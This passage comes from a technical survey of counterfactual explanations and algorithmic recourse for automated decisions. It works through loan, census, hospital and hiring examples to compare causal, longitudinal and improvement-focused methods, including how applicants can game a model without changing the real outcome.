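The person's background variables must stay the same too. *Counterfactuals for the Future* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives the example of a school that wants to tutor the students whose test scores would improve most. Unrecorded factors, such as family income and encouragement from parents, also affect the scores. If these factors stay the same from year to year, the school can infer them from this year's results and use them to predict each student's score next year. If they change a lot, a structural counterfactual may still be right about how a student would have done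 this year with tutoring, but it will predict next year's score poorly.

The same distinction affects the loan applicant who would have had £13,000 in savings on a salary of £50,000, enough for the loan. That calculation keeps her V at £3,000. If V reflects thrift, it will probably persist, and the calculation also works as advice. But if the £3,000 was a one-off gift that she has since spent, a better forecast of her savings on £50,000 is £10,000. Her total would then be £90,000, and the bank would refuse her. The explanation would still be true of the past but would fail as a prediction, even if the causal equations and the bank's model stayed the same.

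De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) formalize this difficulty in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*. They represent "get a degree" as an intervention at time t + τ, when the person finishes, although she enrols at time t. They prove that her features at time t do not determine her structural counterfactual at t + τ unless the background variables have no random variation. One can still predict what will happen on average to people like her.

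Time also affects which change is easiest. Beretta and Cinquini point out that causal models of a single snapshot of data treat effects as if they were immediate. In their example, college improves skill and skill raises salary:

X := U_X
Y := aX + U_Y
Z := bY + U_Z.

Someone who wants a higher salary can go to college, which changes X, or take a training course, which changes Y directly. Suppose a = 2 and she needs two more units of skill. She can get them from one unit of college or two units of training, so a method that minimizes only the size of the change selects college.

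Beretta and Cinquini propose giving each arrow a response time and adding a penalty, λ times the delay, to the cost of an action. If skill takes four years to respond to college and salary takes one year to respond to skill, the cost is 1 + 5λ for college and 2 + λ for training, so training has the lower cost when λ exceeds 0.25. Someone with a deadline, such as a buyer who must move within two months of applying for a loan, could set a strict limit on the delay instead.

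### What records of change add

All the density methods described so far learn from data that record each person only once. Longitudinal data record the same people at two or more times, so they show which changes have happened. In *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, Asemota and Hooker (2024) argue that ordinary density can show only that somebody could have a given profile, while advice requires that the particular person receiving it could reach that profile.

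They compare the proposed change with changes in the records. If Dᵢ is the difference between person i's later and earlier features, the longitudinal distance from x to x′ is

L(x, x′) = min over I of (1/s) Σ ‖(x′ − x) − Dᵢ‖,

where I is any set of s people and the sum runs over that set. In words, one finds the s recorded changes most similar to the proposed one and averages how far they are from it. A Master's with no increase in age scores badly, because everyone who gained a degree between the two measurements also got older. Asemota and Hooker also scale each feature by how much it usually changes, so altering something that rarely changes adds a lot to the distance.

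They tested the measure on hospital records, with a model that predicts acute respiratory failure from 1,350 features recorded at admission. A standard program generated ten counterfactuals for each of 229 patients. When the program could change any feature, about half of its explanations changed something the researchers regarded as immutable, such as religion or hospital ward, and 74% changed a feature with no recorded changes. Fewer than a third of the patients received at least one explanation whose changes had a precedent by this measure. Restricting the program to vital signs solved that problem, but the program then found counterfactuals for only 120 patients. The second measurements were taken only four hours after admission, so a change without precedent in these records may be ordinary over a month.

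Asemota and Hooker also used the longitudinal distance to guide the search for counterfactuals, using census data and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The dataset records each person once, so they simulated later careers. Some people gained qualifications, some swapped jobs with others of similar education, and everyone aged by one to ten years. A search that ignored these histories produced valid counterfactuals 93% of the time, but 84% of its counterfactuals changed features such as race, nationality or marital status. With the longitudinal distance, no counterfactuals changed these features, but validity fell to 53%, and 22% of people received no valid counterfactual. With a threshold of $30,000, which many more people exceed, validity fell only from 96% to 90%.

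The zero is less impressive because the simulation never changed race, nationality or marital status, so the search had no precedent for changing them. The loss of validity is more informative. For a 33-year-old unmarried black woman, one of the ordinary search's best suggestions made her a married white "husband", and the longitudinal search found nothing valid. Asemota and Hooker conclude that if a model relies on features people can't change, an entire group may have no achievable route to a better decision. For a 37-year-old man who had finished high school, the longitudinal search did find a valid route, which was to have a bachelor's degree and a new occupation at 46. This suggestion includes the age increase that was missing from the Master's example, although nobody wrote a rule requiring it.

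Asemota and Hooker acknowledge that precedents are limited evidence. The records don't show whether people made a change on purpose, and people who follow advice may change differently from those in the records.

Longitudinal data can also fail to show the causal direction. Suppose the insurer measures all its customers twice, and their background variables take new values in between. The changes in exercise and sleep then have a correlation of 0.6 under both causal models, so a change of (2, 1.2) has equally many precedents whether exercise improves sleep or sleep drives exercise. A longer series of measurements may help, because a cause usually changes before its effect. De Toni and colleagues describe conditions under which such a series determines the causal graph, among them additive noise that is independent across features and over time. But the longitudinal distance compares only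 the total change between two dates, so it doesn't take into account which feature changed first.

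## How are causal rules written into the search, and how do the explanations change?

Data alone rarely show which features cause which, so people who know the field have to supply some of the causal knowledge. Several methods add this knowledge to the usual search for a nearby valid input. Some adjust how the search measures distance, some penalise or block changes that break a causal rule, and one searches over background variables instead of features.

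### A distance based on the causal model

Mahajan and colleagues change the distance. For a root feature, meaning one with no causes in the causal graph, they keep the usual distance between the old value and the new one. For any other feature v, they use

Dist(x′ᵥ, fᵥ(x′ₚₐ)).

Here x′ᵥ is the feature's new value, x′ₚₐ stands for the new values of its direct causes, and fᵥ is the average value that the causal model predicts from those causes. The formula does not use the feature's old value. The sum over all features is the causal proximity loss, which can replace the distance term in any method that minimises one. Features whose causes are unknown count as roots.

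The loan applicant from earlier has a salary of £40,000 and savings of £11,000. By the ordinary distance, her best option is to raise her savings to £15,000. The causal loss uses the same MADs, £8,000 for salary and £3,000 for savings, but compares her savings with what the causal model predicts, a fifth of her salary. Savings of £15,000 are £7,000 above the predicted £8,000, so that option has a loss of 7,000/3,000, or 2.33. The valid option with the lowest loss is now a salary of £55,556 with savings of £11,111. Those savings match the prediction, so only the salary change counts, and the loss is 15,556/8,000, or 1.94.

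That salary is higher than she needs. She has saved £3,000 more than average for her salary, and if she keeps that advantage, a salary of £48,889 is enough. The causal loss ignores the £3,000 because it compares her with the average person, so even if nothing about her changes, her loss is 1 rather than 0. In an appendix, Mahajan and colleagues show that their loss amounts to comparing a feature's change with the change the model predicts, but this holds only on average across people.

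In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi and colleagues make the same objection, that the method has no explicit abduction step, so it is unclear how it accounts for what is particular to the individual. Their main criticism is that the loss penalises any deliberate change to a caused feature, since such a change moves the feature away from its predicted value. The search therefore tends to change root features instead. In the loan example this only means changing salary instead of savings, but in many causal graphs the roots are characteristics such as birthplace, age and gender. Karimi and colleagues add that a penalty can't guarantee that the result obeys the causal relations, because that depends on the penalty's weight.

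Mahajan and colleagues defend the penalty in their appendix. A standard intervention cuts a feature off from its causes, but they think people can rarely do this. In their example, someone can change how much rent she pays, which affects her savings, but her rent still can't exceed her income. Where people can set a feature independently, Mahajan and colleagues suggest making it a root by removing the arrows into it. For the loan applicant, treating savings this way restores the ordinary distance, and the explanation is about savings again. Karimi and colleagues reply that the result has the same weakness as an ordinary counterfactual explanation, because it doesn't identify the actions that would lead to the new profile.

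### Simple rules and yes-or-no labels

People often know the direction of an effect but not its equation, so Mahajan and colleagues also offer simpler penalties. For a feature that can only increase, such as age, the penalty is

−min(0, x′ᵥ − xᵥ).

Lowering someone's age from 30 to 27 adds a penalty of 3, and raising it adds none. When an increase in x₁ causes an increase in x₂, the method fits a straight line, x₂ = α + βx₁, to the data, with a penalty that discourages a negative slope. This line then replaces fᵥ in the causal loss.

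They handled education and age more crudely. Under their rule, neither education nor age can fall, and age must rise if education does. During training, however, they penalised only decreases in either feature. A counterfactual that added a Master's degree without raising age therefore incurred no penalty, although they counted it as a violation when they scored the results.

Some rules are hard to write down at all, so a third version learns from people's judgements. It first trains a variational autoencoder to generate counterfactuals, and a person labels some of them 1 if the change is possible and 0 if it isn't. Further training then adds the penalty

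(o − exp(−‖x′ − q‖²))²,

where o is the label, q is the labelled counterfactual and x′ is the new one generated for the same person. The exponential is 1 when x′ and q are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The training thus draws new counterfactuals towards the accepted examples and away from the rejected ones. In principle, different users could teach the generator different limits. Afrabandpey and Spranger (2022), in *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints*, point out that Mahajan and colleagues did not test this with real users.

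### What the first experiments found

Mahajan and colleagues compared all three versions with CEM, the method that penalises departures from the data using an autoencoder. They used three datasets:

- **Simple-BN** is artificial. A feature x₃ rises with x₁ and x₂, and the favourable outcome becomes more likely as x₁ and x₂ rise but less likely as x₃ rises. The easiest way to obtain it is to raise x₁ and x₂ alone, which the causal relations don't allow.
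- **Sangiovese** comes from a causal model of Tuscan grape growing, in which more shoots must mean more bunches.
- **Adult** contains census records, and the task is to turn a prediction of low income into one of high income while obeying the rules about age and education.

CEM scored 0 on Simple-BN and about 40% on the other two datasets. All three causal versions scored higher than CEM on every dataset. Nearly all the counterfactuals from every method were valid. The version trained on labels did best on Simple-BN, the full causal loss on Sangiovese, and the simple penalties on Adult. With 100 labels, the label-trained version satisfied the age rule on Adult nearly 80% of the time.

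On Simple-BN and Sangiovese, the score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, one for the rule about increases and one for the rule about decreases. A harmonic mean is zero if either percentage is zero, so CEM could score zero even if some of its counterfactuals satisfied one of the rules.

Mahajan and colleagues conclude that following the data distribution does not ensure that a change is possible. Their results on the Adult dataset are weak evidence for this. To make the task harder, they kept only low earners over 35 and high earners under 45, so younger people in their sample tended to earn more. The settings they list for CEM on Adult also give zero weight to the autoencoder term, which keeps counterfactuals near the data. CEM's low score there probably came from the classifier, which had learned from the same sample that younger people earn more. The results on the other two datasets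 are better evidence because the autoencoder term had a substantial weight.

The comparison also favoured the causal versions, because the score measured how well explanations satisfied rules that those versions had learned or been built to follow. Mahajan and colleagues tuned every method to maximise this score, subject to minimum standards of validity and closeness, but CEM had no way to represent the rules.

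Obeying the rules came with larger changes to the original data. On Sangiovese, the methods that scored higher on the rule moved numerical features further from their original values. On Adult, the causal versions changed more categorical features than CEM did. One man in the data was 41, single and a blue-collar worker, with some college education and his race recorded as "other". A counterfactual from CEM gave him a Master's degree at 41 and left his occupation, race and marital status unchanged. One from the version with simple penalties gave him the degree at 46, but also made him white, married and a white-collar worker. The rules covered only age and education, so they didn't prevent a change of race. The extra changes may come from the autoencoder that generated the counterfactuals rather than from the rules. The experiment doesn't compare the same generator with and without the rules,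 so it can't show which is responsible.

### Searching over what the causes don't explain

In *Counterfactual Explanations as Interventions in Latent Space*, Crupi, Castelnovo and colleagues (2021) present CEILS, a method that keeps the individual information that the causal loss discards. It needs a complete causal graph and works in four steps.

1. For each feature with causes, train a regression model that predicts the feature from them.
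2. Subtract the prediction from the person's actual value. The remainder, or residual, is an estimate of that feature's background variable.
3. Use any existing counterfactual method to find a small change in the residuals and root features that produces the desired decision.
4. Run the fitted equations forwards to turn the result back into ordinary features.

The loan applicant's residual for savings is £3,000. Raising her salary by £8,889 also raises her savings to £12,778, which is just enough for the loan. With the same scaling as before, this counts as a change of 1.11, while adding £4,000 directly to her savings counts as 1.33. The search therefore proposes a salary of £48,889. The causal loss overshot this figure by more than £6,600.

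Crupi and colleagues call a change to a residual a soft intervention, because it adds to the influence of a feature's causes instead of overriding it. Since every equation still holds, the result also fits the definition of a backtracking counterfactual. When people can't set a feature directly, such as a credit rating, CEILS holds its residual fixed but lets the feature change through its causes. The method assumes that each residual adds to the effect of the causes and that no hidden factor affects more than one feature.

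Crupi and colleagues ran a search guided by typical members of the desired class, with and without CEILS. Each cell in the table gives the result without CEILS, then with it. The table reports distance and the number of features changed only for cases that both versions solved.

| Dataset | Valid | Distance | Features changed | Obeys limits on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, main feature changes only through its cause | 63.1% → 99.5% | 1.73 → 1.41 | 1.0 → 1.9 | 0% → 100% |
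| German credit records | 70% → 77% | 2.91 → 2.91 | 2.4 → 2.5 | 100% → 100% |
| Proteins in immune cells | 37.5% → 22.5% | 2.64 → 3.47 | 1.8 → 3.6 | 0% → 100% |
| Bank loans, rating can change directly | 100% → 100% | 1.26 → 1.39 | 1.5 → 1.7 | 98% → 100% |
| Bank loans, rating changes only through its causes | 21.8% → 81.6% | 2.16 → 1.72 | 2.9 → 2.8 | 6% → 100% |

CEILS helped most when an important feature could change only through its causes. The ordinary search could not change the credit rating and found few valid counterfactuals, while CEILS could improve the rating by changing its causes. On the German credit data, CEILS made almost no difference because the only limits were on gender and age, which have no causes in that graph. On the protein data, the limits hindered CEILS, which solved 18 of 80 cases while the ordinary search solved 30.

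The last column overstates CEILS's advantage. Crupi and colleagues used the causal model that CEILS had fitted to calculate the actions each counterfactual would require. If the ordinary search changes a feature's cause but not the feature itself, this calculation implies a separate action to keep the feature from changing. When that action isn't allowed, the ordinary search's counterfactual automatically counts as a failure, while CEILS passes because it is designed to avoid forbidden actions.

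The case of one refused applicant from the bank's records shows both the benefit and a remaining problem. A lower rating is better, and seniority is how long the person has been a customer.

| | Factual instance | Without CEILS | With CEILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Income | 56,700 | 3,700,000 | 56,700 |
| Seniority | 0 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Loan requested | 210,000 | 409,000 | 320,000 |
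| Instalments | 48 | 33.4 | 53.1 |
| Credit rating | 10 | 10 | 9.625 |

Without CEILS, the applicant would need about 65 times their current income to be approved. With CEILS, a longer relationship with the bank improves their rating enough for approval. But the applicant's age stays at 30, which is the same mistake as suggesting a Master's degree without adding the years it takes. Crupi and colleagues acknowledge that seniority should have changed only as a consequence of age. They let it change directly to avoid restricting the ordinary search too much. Both versions also suggest asking for a larger loan. Crupi and colleagues attribute this to the underlying search, which favours profiles that resemble the training data.

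### Later rules and what they cost

Afrabandpey and Spranger apply causal rules at each step of the search. Before each step, their program compares the directions in which a cause and its effect are about to change. For example, if education would rise while age stayed the same or fell, the program cancels the change in education. Four data scientists supplied the rules, and the program used only those that all four agreed on.

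In a blind test on the Adult dataset, 18 people ranked counterfactuals from DiCE, a program that generates several different counterfactuals at once, and from a version of DiCE with the causal rules added. Counterfactuals from the version with rules ranked first 64.4% of the time, and every participant gave them the better average rank. In a second test with 16 people, there was no significant further improvement when the method also accounted for how hard each participant found it to change each feature.

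Rules that constrain only the direction of a change ignore how long the change takes. Markou, Tomaras and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Feasible Counterfactual Exploration incorporating Causality, Sparsity and Density*, present as a success a counterfactual in which a 38-year-old with a high-school diploma has a doctorate by the age of 43.55. It satisfies their rule, which requires only that age rise when education does. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, describe a rule that requires age to rise by at least four years if education rises. The doctorate example would satisfy that rule too, so a realistic rule would need a different minimum for each qualification.

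FCX, the method in the 2024 paper, uses the same penalties as Mahajan and colleagues, plus one for the number of features changed. These are the results for the rule that age can't fall, on Adult and a larger census dataset.

| Method | Trained with the rule | Adult: obeys rule | Adult: features changed | Census: obeys rule | Census: features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCX | Yes | 72.4% | 4.3 | 94.1% | 8.2 |
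| Mahajan and colleagues | Yes | 62.3% | 5.3 | 90.1% | 9.5 |
| CEM | No | 21.9% | 2.1 | 87.0% | 0.5 |
| REVISE | No | 7.3% | 5.5 | 91.0% | 20.3 |
| FACE | No | 32.1% | 5.5 | 73.2% | 12.4 |
| DiCE | No | 11.7% | 3.5 | 93.5% | 9.4 |

On Adult, counterfactuals from the two methods trained with the rule satisfied it about twice as often as those from the best other method. More than a quarter of FCX's counterfactuals still made the person younger, because a penalty discourages violations without forbidding them. On the census data, the advantage nearly disappears. For the rule linking education and age, DiCE (88.4%) and CEM (85.9%) did better than FCX (80.8%), although neither was trained with it. CEM changed only half a feature on average, so it probably left age and education unchanged in most cases, which automatically satisfies both rules. A method can therefore score high by changing these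 features as the rules require or by rarely changing them.

The 2026 version from Markou and colleagues takes its softer constraints from the PC algorithm, which uses statistical tests of independence to draw a causal graph from the data. A penalty then encourages pairs of features to vary together if the graph directly connects them and to vary independently if it doesn't. This penalty reflects the causal graph only loosely. Covariance has no direction, so the penalty is the same whether exercise improves sleep or sleep drives exercise. It also encourages features without a direct link to vary independently, even when they should be correlated for causal reasons. For example, if salary affects savings and savings affect a credit rating, salary and rating will be correlated with no arrow between them.

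Recent work makes the trade-offs of causal constraints hard to judge. *CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark for comparing counterfactual methods, measures four properties, none of them causal: validity, closeness, the share of features changed, and likelihood under an estimated density. A method that moves further from the factual instance to satisfy a causal rule therefore scores worse on closeness and gets no credit for satisfying the rule.

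Papers also define closeness differently, which adds to the difficulty. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* uses a weighted cosine distance, which depends on the proportions between features, not their size. If a profile has only numerical features, doubling every scaled value gives a distance of zero, whereas the MAD-weighted distance would be large.

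## What happens when a person acts on a counterfactual explanation?

An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with more savings may well try to save more. Whether that is good advice depends on what else changes when she acts. Karimi and colleagues address this problem in *Algorithmic Recourse*. Recourse means actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. They object that a counterfactual explanation describes the circumstances that would lead to a favourable decision, but not the actions that would bring those circumstances about.

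### A raise that brings savings with it

Their main example is an applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000.

Her total is $200,000. If she can change one feature while the other stays the same, she needs either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in savings. The search for the nearest counterfactual returns the increase in savings.

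Now suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so that savings := 0.3 × salary + U, where U is a background variable. A raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 to her savings. Her total rises by 10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = $25,000, which is the amount she lacks. An explanation that treats the two features as independent recommends a raise of $25,000, two and a half times what she needs.

The advice to save $5,000 also works, because savings affect no other feature here. The objection is that it demands too much effort. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by dividing each change by the feature's range in the data, so saving $5,000 takes about twice as much effort as getting a $10,000 raise. If every dollar took the same effort, saving would take half as much as the raise, and the causal search would recommend it too. For this applicant, the two searches choose different features only if the range of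 salaries is between two and five times the range of savings.

The example also ignores time, which is Beretta and Cinquini's criticism of causal models of a single snapshot. Taken literally, the example describes someone who saves 30% of $75,000, or $22,500, a year, so she would have the missing $5,000 in under three months without changing anything.

### When side effects work against the advice

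In the loan example, the side effect of a raise helps the applicant. Karimi and colleagues also describe a team choosing where to put its rice paddy to get a better yield. A counterfactual explanation may say that a higher altitude would raise the predicted yield. But the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so moving the paddy uphill also makes it colder, and the predicted yield may not change.

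Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give a similar case with numbers. A lender grants a cash loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so an ordinary explanation asks for 0.5 more income. If people spend a share α of any extra income, however, a raise of δ widens the gap by only (1 − α)δ, and she needs

δ = 0.5 / (1 − α).

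If α is 0.8, she needs a raise of 2.5, five times the raise given in the explanation. If α is 1, she spends the whole raise, so no raise is large enough.

### What people assume when they treat an explanation as advice

Karimi and colleagues identify two hidden assumptions behind such advice. The first is that the differences between the factual and counterfactual instances can be used as a list of actions, so that someone who makes those changes will end up at the counterfactual instance. The second is that distance measures effort, so that the nearest counterfactual instance is the easiest to reach.

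If a person changes exactly the features that differ between them and the counterfactual instance, they provably reach that instance if and only if those features have no descendants, meaning other features they affect directly or indirectly. The proof sets aside special cases, such as an effect that is flat over the range in question. If no feature affects any other, acting on the explanation always works.

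An applicant can get the loan without matching the counterfactual instance. If she raises her salary to $100,000, her savings grow to $32,500 and her total to $262,500, far more than she needs. To match the counterfactual instance, which keeps her savings at $25,000, she would have to get rid of the extra $7,500. Ordinary distance measures assume that holding a feature constant takes no effort, which isn't always true. The rice growers, for example, would need a greenhouse to keep the temperature constant on higher ground.

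### Searching for the cheapest action

The alternative is to search over actions instead of over counterfactual instances. Karimi and colleagues propose to

minimise cost(A; x) over the permitted actions A, subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x), where x′ = F_A(F⁻¹(x)).

The new instance x′ is the structural counterfactual from Pearl's three-step procedure. Karimi and colleagues also allow a condition that x′ be plausible, so a method can follow the causal relations and keep x′ close to the data.

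If each feature is a function fᵢ of its direct causes plus a background term, the new instance has a simple formula:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ if the person acts on feature i, and
x′ᵢ = xᵢ + fᵢ(new causes) − fᵢ(old causes) if she doesn't.

When the applicant gets a $10,000 raise, her savings become 25,000 + 0.3 × 85,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $28,000. Her background variable cancels out, so she keeps the $2,500 by which her savings already exceeded 30% of her salary. Existing search programs can use this formula as a constraint. However, the method requires the true causal model, which Karimi and colleagues concede is rarely known.

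### Overriding a cause or adding to it

The formula assumes a hard intervention, the standard kind, which overrides a feature's causes. Many real actions are additive instead, like the soft interventions in CEILS. Karimi and colleagues give the example of someone who borrows money from her family while continuing to save part of her salary. For such an additive intervention, the formula becomes

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ + fᵢ(new causes) − fᵢ(old causes).

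The choice between an additive and a hard intervention can change the lender's decision. Suppose the applicant gets a $4,000 raise and borrows $3,000 from her family. If we treat the borrowing as an additive intervention, her savings rise by $3,000 plus 30% of the raise, to $29,200, and her total is 79,000 + 5 × 29,200 = $225,000, just enough for approval. If we treat it as a hard intervention that sets her savings at $28,000, the raise adds nothing to them, her total is $219,000, and the lender refuses her.

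Sometimes the person can choose between a hard intervention, which overrides a variable's usual causes, and one that adds to their effect. A greenhouse overrides the effect of altitude on temperature, while farmers without one have to accept that effect. In other cases there is no choice. An insulin injection adds to what the patient's body already regulates, while an amputation is a hard intervention.

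A causal model also separates two ideas that earlier methods treated as one. If features don't affect one another, a feature that nobody can act on can't change at all. Once they do, there are three cases:

- **Immutable** features, such as race, must not change by any route. Karimi and colleagues therefore also rule out acting on their causes, so treating race as immutable makes birthplace immutable too.
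- **Mutable but non-actionable** features, such as the credit score discussed earlier, are closed only to direct action.
- **Actionable** features, such as a bank balance, are open to direct change, sometimes under conditions. Someone on a temporary visa may be unable to apply for credit, for example, and a patient may need to get their blood pressure under control before heart surgery.

### Effort on the German credit data

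Karimi and colleagues tried their method on German credit records with four features: gender, age, amount of credit and repayment period. Gender could not change, age could only rise, and people could choose the amount. The repayment period could change only as a result of a change in the amount. They fitted the causal equations by linear regression and measured effort as before, dividing each deliberate change by the feature's range.

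One man in the data was 32, and the model rated him a risky customer.

| | Age | Credit | Repayment period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual instance | 32 | $1,938 | 24 months |
| Ordinary counterfactual | 38 | $1,938 | 24 months |
| Cheapest intervention | 33 | $1,138 | 22 months |

The ordinary advice was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period by two months. Karimi and colleagues calculated that following the causal advice took 42% less effort. Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, ordinary advice took on average 39% more effort than causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

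The causal advice was certain to have a cost no higher than that of any ordinary advice that is permitted and works, because the causal search chooses the lowest-cost action from a set that includes such advice. Only the size of the advantage is an empirical result, and it depends on a cost function that counts changes to the features people act on but not the changes that follow from them. It also depends on the fitted equations, which Karimi and colleagues used both to choose the actions and to predict their effects, without observing anyone who actually waited or borrowed less.

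Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, show how much the advice depends on how hard each feature is assumed to be to change. They varied this difficulty while keeping the causal graph fixed, using partly artificial loan data and records of credit-card clients in Taiwan. The advice concentrated on features near the start of the causal graph when those were easy to change, and shifted to features near the end when those were easy instead. In one test on the loan data, they ruled out direct changes to savings, but savings still changed substantially because other features changed.

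### Features are not actions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a person told to raise their income might find a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours, and that these actions affect other features differently. In their main example, the lender considers income and length of employment. A new job raises income but resets length of employment, so the person may reach the recommended income and still be turned down. Someone who stays in their job and waits for a raise increases both, so a smaller increase in income may be enough.

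Suppose the lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of pounds to twice her years in her current job, and approves the loan if the total is at least 60. An applicant who earns £50,000 and has been in her job for three years scores 56, so the explanation is that she would get the loan if she earned £4,000 more. If she moves to a new job that pays £54,000, her years in the job reset to zero and her score falls to 54. If she stays another year and gets a £2,000 raise, she scores 52 + 8 = 60 and gets the loan.

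A causal graph of the features doesn't solve this by itself. The intervention do(income = 54,000) has the same predicted effects however she gets the money, but the two actions change her length of employment in opposite directions. The causal model would need to include the actions as well as the features. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that one action can change several features at once, but leave the problem to later work.

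Barocas and colleagues also discuss timing. Suppose an applicant could qualify with $5,000 more income or six more months in his job. If it would take six months of gruelling work to earn the raise, he might as well wait. If he needs credit at once and can move to a better-paid job, income may be the more useful feature to mention. The lender usually doesn't know which situation he is in.

They regard gaming as a special case of the same problem. A decision-maker who asks for a change in a feature usually has a particular way of achieving it in mind, but there may be others. A lender that asks for higher savings probably imagines the applicant spending less. An applicant who instead borrows from her family ends up with the same bank balance but is no more likely to repay the loan.

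### Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but the model's score only predicts this. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) therefore distinguishes acceptance, a favourable prediction, from improvement, a favourable change in the real outcome. Gaming means getting acceptance without improvement.

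One example is a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. In the artificial data, 91% of vaccinated visitors and 9% of unvaccinated visitors are free of the disease, and symptoms match infection 95% of the time. The fitted model admits everyone without symptoms. The example assigns a cost of 0.1 to hiding symptoms and 0.5 to getting vaccinated, so the method of Karimi and colleagues advises people to hide their symptoms with cough drops. This advice is consistent with every causal relation among the features, but following it does not change whether a person is infected. Among people who follow it, the model's accuracy falls from about 95% to about 5%.

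König and colleagues therefore add the real outcome Y to the causal model. Causal recourse looks for the cheapest action a that makes a favourable prediction Ŷ likely enough. Improvement-focused causal recourse looks for the cheapest action such that

P(Y = 1 after acting | x, do(a)) ≥ γ,

where γ is the chosen level of confidence. Only causes of Y can change Y, so the method never recommends acting on symptoms. One version uses a full SCM and is specific to the individual. Another needs only the causal graph and averages over people who share the features that the action can't affect. For vaccination, these might be visitors from the same postcode.

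People also need to know whether improving will get them accepted. If the model's average score among people who act equals their chance γ of a good outcome, and the model accepts scores above t, then the share it accepts is at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t).

Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t, so the average can reach γ only if the model accepts enough people. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, it must accept at least 90%.

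König and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated datasets, with ten runs of 200 people each. In the table, the two causal methods use the individual version with a target of 95%. "Other models" were retrained on the same data and have similar accuracy. Costs are comparable only within a dataset.

| Dataset | Method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by other models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
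| Three features, all causes | Nearest counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Three features, one an effect | Nearest counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| | Causal recourse | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.18 |
| | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programming skill | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
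| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid screening | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

On the programming data, nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended that applicants polish their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or more experience.

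In the first dataset, every feature causes the outcome, so nobody can game the model. Causal recourse still improved the outcome for only about half of the people, because it was designed only to get them past a score of 0.5. Improvement-focused recourse required about two-thirds more effort and moved people further past the threshold, which probably explains why other models accepted nearly all of them. Some of its robustness therefore probably comes from this wider margin rather than from its choice of features. On the Covid data, gaming also worked on other models, because they were trained on the same data, in which nobody hid their symptoms.

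On the programming data, improvement took about 100 times as much effort as gaming. An applicant who only wants an interview, and expects the model to stay the same, would reasonably choose the GitHub profile. König and colleagues reply that if a company promises to honour such advice, it commits itself to misjudging people, and if it makes no promise, applicants risk wasting their effort. They accept that gaming may be justified when a model is used for a morally questionable purpose.

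They also limit their argument to recourse. Advice to get vaccinated would not help someone contest a decision based on a spurious association between Covid risk and their country of origin.

### When many people follow the advice

If many people act on the same advice, they change the data that the next model learns from. In the Covid example, König and colleagues retrained the model on equal numbers of people before and after they followed the advice. Symptoms had become less informative, and the new model rejected everyone who was unvaccinated. After that, cough drops helped only visitors who were already vaccinated.

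König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study this effect in general. They call a recourse method performatively valid if everyone who would be accepted by the original model after acting would also be accepted by the best possible model retrained on any mixture of old and new data. Assuming that no hidden factor affects several variables, they prove that this can fail only if people change variables that are effects of the outcome, or if information about those variables influences who gets advice or what advice they get.

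To show the harm from acting on effects, they describe a psychiatric hospital that decides each day whether a patient can safely go out. It has a general score C, and a short examination E reflects how the patient is that day. The equations are

Y := C + U_Y
E := Y + U_E,

where the patient is safe if Y is at least 0, and C, U_Y and U_E are independent standard normal variables. The best model lets a patient out if C + E ≥ 0. A patient with C = −1 can therefore succeed by giving answers that raise E to 1. Among patients who score 1 honestly, half of those with C = −1 are safe. Among those who only changed their answers, the examination says nothing, and about 16% are safe. Once the hospital retrains on data that include such patients, the chance for this combination falls below one half, and the model refuses them all.

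Acting on causes can fail too. In another example, half of all applicants for a programming job have a degree. Each applicant has a level of autonomy between 0 and 1, which the employer can't see. Applicants are qualified if their autonomy exceeds 0.45 with a degree or 0.55 without one. They are active on GitHub only if they have a degree or are qualified, and everyone who meets either condition is active. The employer rejects inactive applicants, who all lack a degree and have an autonomy of at most 0.55.

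Suppose they all follow the advice to get a degree. Their qualifications improve, but only the 18% or so with autonomy above 0.45 become qualified. They now look the same as the original degree-holders, 55% of whom are qualified. If they make up a fifth of the retraining data, the share of qualified people in the combined group falls to about 43%, and the new model rejects the whole group. The advice then fails for those who followed it and harms people who already had degrees.

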